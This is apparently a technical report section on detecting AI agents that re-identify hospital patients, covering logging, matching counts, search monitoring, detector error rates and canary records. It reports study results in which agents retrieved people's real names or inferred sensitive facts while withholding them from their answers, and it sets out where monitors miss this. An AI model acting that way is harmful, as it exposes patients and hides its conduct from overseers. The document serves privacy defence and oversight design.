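A reporting tool that has used up its privacy budget should refuse new questions but keep returning the noisy answers it has already released. If the amount of budget each question uses is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the data, the refusal reveals nothing about any patient. The tool should return a clear message that the budget is used up, so that the agent doesn't keep rephrasing the question or invent a figure.

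Resetting the budget each month would weaken the guarantee, since twelve monthly budgets of 1 on the same records allow a total of 12 over the year. Separate budgets for each member of staff add up the same way if colleagues pool their answers. The hospital therefore needs one budget for the whole registry, and needs to hold part of it back so that a single agent can't use it all in a morning.

The size of that budget should depend on how precise the answers have to be. An ε of 1 allows ten counts with an average error of 10, or a hundred counts with an average error of 100. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an alternative, in which the analyst states the accuracy needed and the tool uses as little of the budget as it can to reach it. That suits a decision that depends on a reliable figure, but an agent shouldn't be able to set the accuracy itself, because a single count with an average error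 of 1 would use an entire budget of ε = 1.

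## Detecting re-identification in use

Limits and noise make re-identification less likely, but the hospital can't use them to detect when it has happened. If the hospital gives its assistant more than the strict policy allows, such as the four original fields and a general web search, it also needs to monitor how the assistant uses them.

### What each party can see

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including its tool calls, their results and any visible reasoning. Often only one party has the whole trajectory, and the others see parts of it.

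| Party | What it sees | What it misses | What it should log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Queries to the registry and the records returned | Web searches, reasoning and the final answer | User, session, patient code, fields returned and matching count |
| Agent's operator | The whole trajectory | What people do with the answer | Calls in order, outgoing searches, sub-agents, saved notes and recipients |
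| Model provider | Prompts and outputs from many customers | Whether a guess about a patient is right | Account, time and the result of any automatic check |
| Search engine or website | Search terms or page requests | The registry's results and the conversation | Only what its own security requires |

The data holder has to supply the matching count because it has the registry. Only the operator can compare a web search with the tool results that preceded it. If a software firm runs the hospital's agent, both organisations need to log the same session number, or nobody can connect the search with the records behind it. The Model Context Protocol has no built-in audit trail, so they have to add this logging themselves.

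A model provider can notice patterns within an account, such as hundreds of descriptions of people, each followed by a request to name the person. It might also notice that two customers' prompts describe the same patient. But looking for such overlaps would mean linking the patient's records, so the provider should have a strong reason to do it.

Outside websites receive the least information, but an agent's searches alone can reveal a lot. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) used 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's private documents and the web. A second model read only the agent's web searches and tried to infer what the documents said. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0 per cent of tasks. On one set of 100 tasks, the usual second model found leaks in 38.3 per cent, while Claude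 Opus 4.7 found them in 52.0 per cent. The leaks were business facts rather than patients' identities, and the second model had every search in order, which a single website usually wouldn't.

### The privacy cost of logs

A complete log can undo the minimisation. The hospital's four tools each return one field, but a log that stores all four results under the stay code contains the combined record the design was meant to avoid. Lahjouji and Colaco list logging systems among the places where an intruder could read sensitive data that never appears in the final answer.

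Logging the model's reasoning adds inferences to that record. Qiao and colleagues examined 4,000 runs with visible reasoning and found the sensitive conclusion in the reasoning of 82.4 per cent. Ordinary sessions should produce fewer such conclusions, but a hospital that stored all its assistant's reasoning would gradually build a file of guesses about its patients, and some of those guesses would be false.

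For routine monitoring, the hospital can log which fields a tool returned, whether the matching count was below 11, and whether a search contained the patient's name, without logging the field values or other content. A program inside the hospital has to work these out during the session. The log still needs protection because it shows which patients are easy to identify and which staff asked about them.

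Investigators need the full trajectory to understand an alert. The hospital could encrypt trajectories, require two people to open one, and delete them along with the conversations unless an investigation is under way. Early deletion protects patients but limits how far back investigators can look.

### A falling matching count

In the bed planner's session, the number of matching patients falls from about 12,500 to 626, then 13, then about two. Most ordinary sessions with the four original tools end below 11, so an alert on every low count would flag most of them. A better signal is a count that keeps falling after the agent has the data it needs for the task. For example, someone should check why an agent retrieves the patient's earlier admissions after the planner has chosen a rehabilitation place.

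The count also has to cover earlier sessions. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 invented cases in which a sensitive relation becomes apparent only when an agent combines records from several sessions. In tests of six memory systems, the risk depended more on how the remembered facts connect than on the facts themselves. A list of returned fields would therefore miss much of the risk unless the log also records which results concern the same patient.

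### Queries that differ by one person

Group totals need a different check. If A and B are the groups behind two totals, the detector counts the people who are in one group but not the other:

d = |A \ B| + |B \ A|

For the ward of 12 patients and the same ward without its one Harbour patient, d is 1. The detector could raise an alert whenever d is between 1 and 10. It has to compare each new query with earlier ones from everyone who might share results, but a computer can make even 1,000 comparisons very quickly. To catch disclosures that require combining several totals, the hospital also needs query auditing that treats each total as an equation.

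Some of these alerts will come from innocent work, such as running the same ward report on two days. They are still useful, because the two reports together can disclose a patient's data whatever the manager intended.

### Searches that use tool results

The operator can compare each outgoing search with the results already in the conversation. A search for "rehabilitation places in Harbour" uses one fact about the patient and has an obvious purpose. A search for a Harbour teacher who fell ill in the second week of January combines the district, the admission week and an occupation the agent has inferred.

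Gurung and colleagues developed a way to score such searches as they accumulate. A classifier estimates the chance that all the recent searches together reveal something private, then makes the same estimate without the newest batch. The difference is how much the newest batch added to that chance. They used the scores to train an agent to search more discreetly. Private information leaked in 6.5 per cent of tasks when they trained on both this difference and each batch's own score, and in 15.1 per cent when they trained only on each batch's own score. This result is indirect evidence that a monitor should assess searches together.

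The same kind of linking can happen between internal tools. A detector can look for the act described in the privacy instruction that Ko and colleagues gave their agents, which is linking records in an identified file and an anonymous one through attributes they share. The instruction specifically mentions timestamps and counts. At the hospital, a detector could flag a session that uses district and date to match names on the transport list to admission records.

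### A search for the patient's name

Unlike most observers, the hospital knows who the patient is. It can therefore run a small program that looks up the patient's name from the stay code, compares it with each outgoing search and returns only "yes" or "no". If neither the user nor any tool supplied the name, a match is strong evidence that the agent re-identified the patient.

In the tests by Wen and Li, more than 99 per cent of runs in which the agent searched for the interviewee's real name ended in a correct identification. How many identifications this signal would catch depends on the model. Kimi K3 searched for the name in about seven-eighths of the cases it got right. GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off searched for it in 6 per cent of all interviews but identified 39 per cent of the people. The hospital therefore has to measure how many identifications the signal catches with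 the model it uses.

The check also misses wrong identifications, because the agent would then search for someone else's name. Flagging every search for a person's name would catch these, but would also flag searches for doctors and authors of medical papers.

### Why final answers are not enough

Reading only what the agent tells the user can miss re-identification, though it would be simpler. When Wen and Li instructed agents to protect privacy, 989 runs withheld the person's name. Of these, 37 per cent had already retrieved the name, and 58 per cent still described the person's distinguishing details. One agent made eight searches, two of which contained the person's real name, and received eight pages naming that person. It then returned an empty list of candidates.

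| Model, instructed to protect privacy | Runs that named anyone, out of 143 | Runs that retrieved the right name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 0 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, reasoning off | 19 | 71% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave four names, all wrong, so its answers look about as safe as those of GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest setting, but it retrieved the right name more than three times as often. Retrieving a page that contains the right name doesn't prove that the model made the connection, but anyone who reads the trajectory can find the name there.

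The 4,000 runs that Qiao and colleagues examined show how often reasoning and answers leak separately:

| Where the conclusion appeared | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 2,855 |
| Reasoning only | 440 (11.0%) |
| Answer only | 402 |
| Neither | 303 |

A monitor that read only the answers would miss 440 of the 3,697 leaks, and one that read only the reasoning would miss nearly as many. With some models, a monitor can read only the answers. GPT-5.4, for example, provided no reasoning text for Qiao and colleagues to check.

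### Detectors with published results

No one appears to have published a test of a detector for agents that re-identify people by combining tool results. Lahjouji and Colaco call monitoring of an agent's intermediate steps "largely unaddressed". A few detectors for related problems give some idea of what to expect.

Liu and colleagues compared SafeNLIDB, which they trained to audit database questions, with an earlier checker called Guard. Guard flagged between 73 and 90 per cent of the harmless conversations, depending on its underlying model, while SafeNLIDB flagged about 16 per cent. Guard's high detection rates are therefore poor evidence that it can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

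Gurung and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise revealing web searches. It caught 76.3 per cent of the leaks in its test set, and 62.5 per cent of its alerts were correct. Leaks made up 28.9 per cent of the test cases, which implies that the classifier also flagged about 19 per cent of the harmless ones. Before training, the same model had flagged almost everything.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, scored whole conversations, including some in which a user gradually collects facts about a person. They measured how often a bad conversation scored higher than a harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. With a fixed formula that gave most weight to accumulated facts, it happened only 15.9 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the harmless conversations, which were about famous people such as Marie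 Curie and so contained more names and places. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure rose to 67.8 per cent when they dropped a different signal, which tracks how far a conversation has moved from its opening topic.

A small trained network ranked these conversations perfectly, but the training and test conversations came from the same templates. When Mishra and colleagues tested a version of it on kinds of misuse missing from its training, it averaged only 64.7 per cent. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect a detector trained on other kinds of misuse to recognise re-identification.

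GPT-4o-mini also ranked the conversations perfectly after reading them in full. This cost about $0.0003 per conversation, so checking 100,000 sessions would cost about $30. Privacy is a bigger concern than the price, because an outside company would receive every transcript.

### Most alerts will be false

Suppose hospital staff run 100,000 sessions a year and 100 of them re-identify a patient. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these sessions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would raise 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts would be correct. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the hospital would spend 522 hours a year to find 90 cases.

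In general, if b is the share of sessions that are bad, t the share of bad sessions that the detector catches and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then

Share of alerts that are real = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this to the published detectors. They detect different things, so the last column illustrates the problem but does not predict how they would perform at a hospital.

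| Detector | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Real alerts, if 1 session in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | 90% | 2% | 4.3% |
| Mishra and colleagues, trained network | 100% | Up to 1% | About 9% |
| SafeNLIDB, on requests for everyone except a protected group | 96% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| Gurung and colleagues, search classifier | 76.3% | About 19% | 0.4% |

The network's figures come from invented bad conversations and real harmless ones, so it may partly have learned to tell invented text from real text.

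For at least half the alerts to be real, the hospital's detector could flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of harmless sessions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets this target, the hospital would need to run it on about 3,300 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Nobody knows how common bad sessions are. If they made up 1 in 100 sessions instead of 1 in 1,000, about 31 per cent of the original detector's alerts would be real.

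A narrow signal may be more useful than a broad one. If the check for the patient's name caught only 60 per cent of bad sessions but flagged just 0.05 per cent of harmless ones, it would raise about 110 alerts a year, 60 of them real. The hospital would miss 40 cases, but staff could investigate every alert properly. They could use weaker signals, such as a fall in the matching count, to decide which alerts to open first.

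### Testing the detector with fictitious records

Reviewers learn little about what a detector misses by reading a random sample of sessions. In the hospital example, ten bad sessions are among the nearly 98,000 that raised no alert. A reviewer who read 300 of these would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding even one.

The hospital can instead create fictitious patients and run test sessions in which an agent is known to re-identify them. It can reuse the invented web pages and both the ordinary and the explicit requests from the earlier agent test. Whoever reviews the alerts shouldn't know which sessions are tests. If the detector catches 90 of 100 test sessions, its true detection rate on sessions like these is probably between 82 and 95 per cent.

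Fictitious records can also help detect misuse, because nobody has a clinical reason to look them up. They detect bulk collection much better than a search for one person. With 20 fictitious patients among 200,000 real ones, a program that opens 10,000 records at random has a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one fictitious record. A planner who looks up 30 patients has a 0.3 per cent chance, and a colleague looking for a particular neighbour has almost no chance.

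In a working hospital, staff must not reserve a bed for an invented patient, and researchers must not count one. The program that computes matching counts must also leave out the invented records, or it will overstate how many patients share a real patient's details. Each invented name and set of details should be checked against the registry to make sure they don't resemble those of a real patient.

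### What logs cannot show

A model can identify someone from its own knowledge, as some of Wen and Li's agents did without web search. That leaves no query or search result to log. When search is available, the model may search for the name straight away, as Kimi K3 did in 166 interviews, and that query can reveal the identification. Switching off web search reduces the risk of re-identification but also removes this evidence.

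The hospital's logs also can't show what happens after data leave its systems. A planner may read the assistant's answer and recognise a neighbour. Someone may copy a transfer request into another model, or a partner organisation may match an exported table with its own records. The hospital can log the export, including who received it, which fields it contained and how many people matched each row. It can't log the later linkage, so re-identification may have occurred even in a year without alerts.

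### After an alert

Mishra and colleagues recommend a graded response. The system first warns the user and asks what they are trying to do. It then adds checks such as a second login, moves the session to a more cautious model, and finally ends the session if the risk continues. They also suggest attaching a short record of the signals that caused the alert, compiled from the logs rather than written by a model.

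The hospital could adapt this as follows:

1. Pause web search and any tool that returns names, for that session only. Planners can continue in the ward record, so the pause doesn't delay care.
2. Suspend automatic deletion of the trajectory, including the records of any sub-agents and saved notes.
3. Have a reviewer look at the signals first and open the trajectory only if they justify it. The reviewer should use the yes-or-no name check instead of searching for the patient, which would repeat the re-identification and send more clues to outside companies.
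4. Establish where the name or description went. It may be in an answer, a transfer request, the agent's memory or a search provider's records.
5. Delete the copies the hospital controls and ask other recipients to delete theirs. A sealed copy of the evidence may have to remain until the investigation ends.
6. Assess the harm to the patient and to anyone the agent named by mistake. The data protection officer then decides whether the hospital has to inform a regulator or the people affected.
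7. Correct the tool or instruction that made the linkage possible, and test the repair on new people. Record whether the alert was real, so that the hospital learns its detector's actual error rates.

An alert alone is not grounds for disciplining anyone. In the hospital example, 96 per cent of alerts are false, and some of the real ones come from an agent that linked records during an ordinary request. The trajectory can help separate these cases because it shows whether the user asked for a name or the agent searched for one unprompted.
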